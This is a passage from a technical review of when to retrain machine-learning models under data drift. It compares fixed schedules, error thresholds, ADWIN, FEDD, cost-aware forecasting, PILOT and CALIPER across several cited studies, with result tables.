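Refitting a model regularly can also hide slow drift, because the model adapts to it. Suppose payment volume rises by 0.002 per hour, and the baseline contains a level and a daily wave but no trend. If the operator fits the baseline once, to the first ten days, its forecasts are about 2.2 too low 1,000 hours later. With daily refitting to the latest ten days, the next day's forecasts are too low by an average of about 0.26, roughly half the standard deviation of the noise, however long the rise continues.

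Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, found this effect in an experiment with classifiers. The detector, ADWIN, compares the average error in the older and newer parts of a window of adjustable length. When the classifier updated itself after every labelled record, ADWIN triggered an average of only 1.1 retrainings per run with abrupt drift and 0.96 with gradual drift. The updates kept the errors too stable for the detector to react.

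If only accuracy matters, this is good news, because the model had already adapted. In all 54 comparisons with such updates, the choice of retraining policy made no practically significant difference. But an operator cannot conclude from the absence of alarms that customers or sensors have not changed. Monitoring the errors of a frozen copy of the early model would make slow change visible.

### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

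Dasari also compared retraining policies for classifiers that stay fixed between retrainings. The full study included 3,933 runs on artificial data, network-intrusion records and Lending Club loans. Each run allowed at most 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and each new model took effect after a delay. The table gives accuracy after the drift on the artificial data.

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
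|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When recent errors exceed a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When ADWIN detects drift | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule did best on abrupt and gradual drift. The error-threshold policy had the highest accuracy under recurring drift, but its lead over the schedule was not statistically significant. With short deployment delays, that policy triggered retraining an average of 11.7 times before the drift and not at all after it.

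Much of this waste came from the low threshold. The policy retrained when the average error over 200 records passed 27%, compared with a normal error rate of 23.8%. If errors are independent, that average has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so the threshold was only about one standard deviation above normal. A higher threshold would have left more retrainings for the drift. The result is therefore weak evidence against error-triggered retraining in general, though it shows how much harm false alarms do when retrainings are limited.

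The study assumes that labels arrive immediately, which they do not in fraud detection. Dasari considered a dataset of real card payments but rejected it. Between its two halves, 190 of 428 features had shifted significantly, yet the classifier did not consistently lose accuracy. ADWIN used up its budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations.

Drift alarms can save work when retraining is expensive. In *Prepared for the Unknown*, Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025) tested them on forecasts of processor and memory use at the bank ING, using 16 series from eight machines over about nine months. The existing system retrained every model monthly. The alternative checked each week for an alarm from FEDD, which compares features such as variance, autocorrelation and the rate of turning points between an eight-week window and a two-week window.

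Compared with monthly retraining, retraining after alarms reduced the number of retrainings by 50% to 67%. Forecast errors were lower for seven series, higher for eight and the same for one. Most differences were small, but one machine's errors rose by 5.7% for processor use and 19.2% for memory use. That machine had frequent, short changes, and FEDD stops monitoring for a while after each alarm to collect a new reference. The researchers suggest monthly retraining for such series and alarms for the rest.

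None of FEDD's listed features measures the average level, so it would probably detect a simple jump in the level mainly while one of its windows contains data from both sides of it. A time shift over whole cycles would also leave the features almost unchanged.

*Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) reports that malware classifiers retrained only after drift was detected were about as accurate as those retrained at every interval.

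### Forecasting whether retraining will pay

A drift alarm does not show whether a new model would be worth its cost. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) treat this as the main question in *When to retrain a machine learning model*. They add the model's errors over time to a fixed cost α for each retraining. Their method forecasts the accuracy of the current model and of possible future models, then retrains if doing so is expected to lower this total, allowing for uncertainty.

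On electricity-market data, the best possible schedule retrained 5.6 times on average when α was 0.1 and never when α was 0.9. ADWIN at the 5% level retrained once on average in both cases because it does not account for cost. The forecasting method retrained 2.5 times on average when α was 0.1 and 0.1 times when α was 0.9.

| Policy | Total cost, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| ADWIN at the 5% level | 2.47 | 3.27 |
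| Forecasting method | 2.24 | 2.69 |
| Best possible schedule | 1.93 | 2.68 |

Over the full range of costs, the forecasting method did best on six of seven data sets, though some of its leads were tiny. On the seventh, flight delays, an earlier cost-based method did slightly better.

When a model forecasts a time series, the true values become known as time passes, so its errors can guide retraining directly. Kwak, Jung and Park (2027), in *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting*, introduce PILOT, a small neural network that predicts from recent errors whether the average error will rise over the next 48 hours. They compared it with six retraining policies on eight data sets, using three forecasting models. PILOT had the best average rank with each model, and forecast errors were significantly lower with PILOT in 14 of 18 comparisons. About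 71% of its retrainings came when errors were about to rise, compared with 48% for a fixed schedule and 52% for ADWIN.

To test whether timing alone explained the gains, the researchers also compared PILOT with a schedule that spaced the same number of retrainings evenly. PILOT had lower errors on seven of eight data sets, but this comparison probably overstates its advantage. On the hourly data set ETTh1, PILOT had an error of 0.450 and the evenly spaced schedule had 0.562. The ordinary fixed schedule, which is also evenly spaced and has almost the same number of retrainings, had 0.451, and two such similar schedules should not differ that much.

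PILOT also reacts with a delay, because it uses only completed forecasts. Each forecast covers 96 steps, so with hourly data the latest usable one was made four days earlier.

After a sudden change, the operator also has to decide how much new data to collect before retraining. Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026) propose a test for this, called CALIPER, in *When to Retrain after Drift*. It predicts each new value from earlier transitions between consecutive values, giving more weight to those that started from a similar state. Retraining begins once there are enough similar states and closer matching no longer increases the accumulated prediction error. On four data sets, with three types of model, CALIPER matched or beat retraining on the best fixed amount of data. The method assumes that similar states lead to similar next states, so it suits machines and other physical systems better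 than a stream of unrelated payments.
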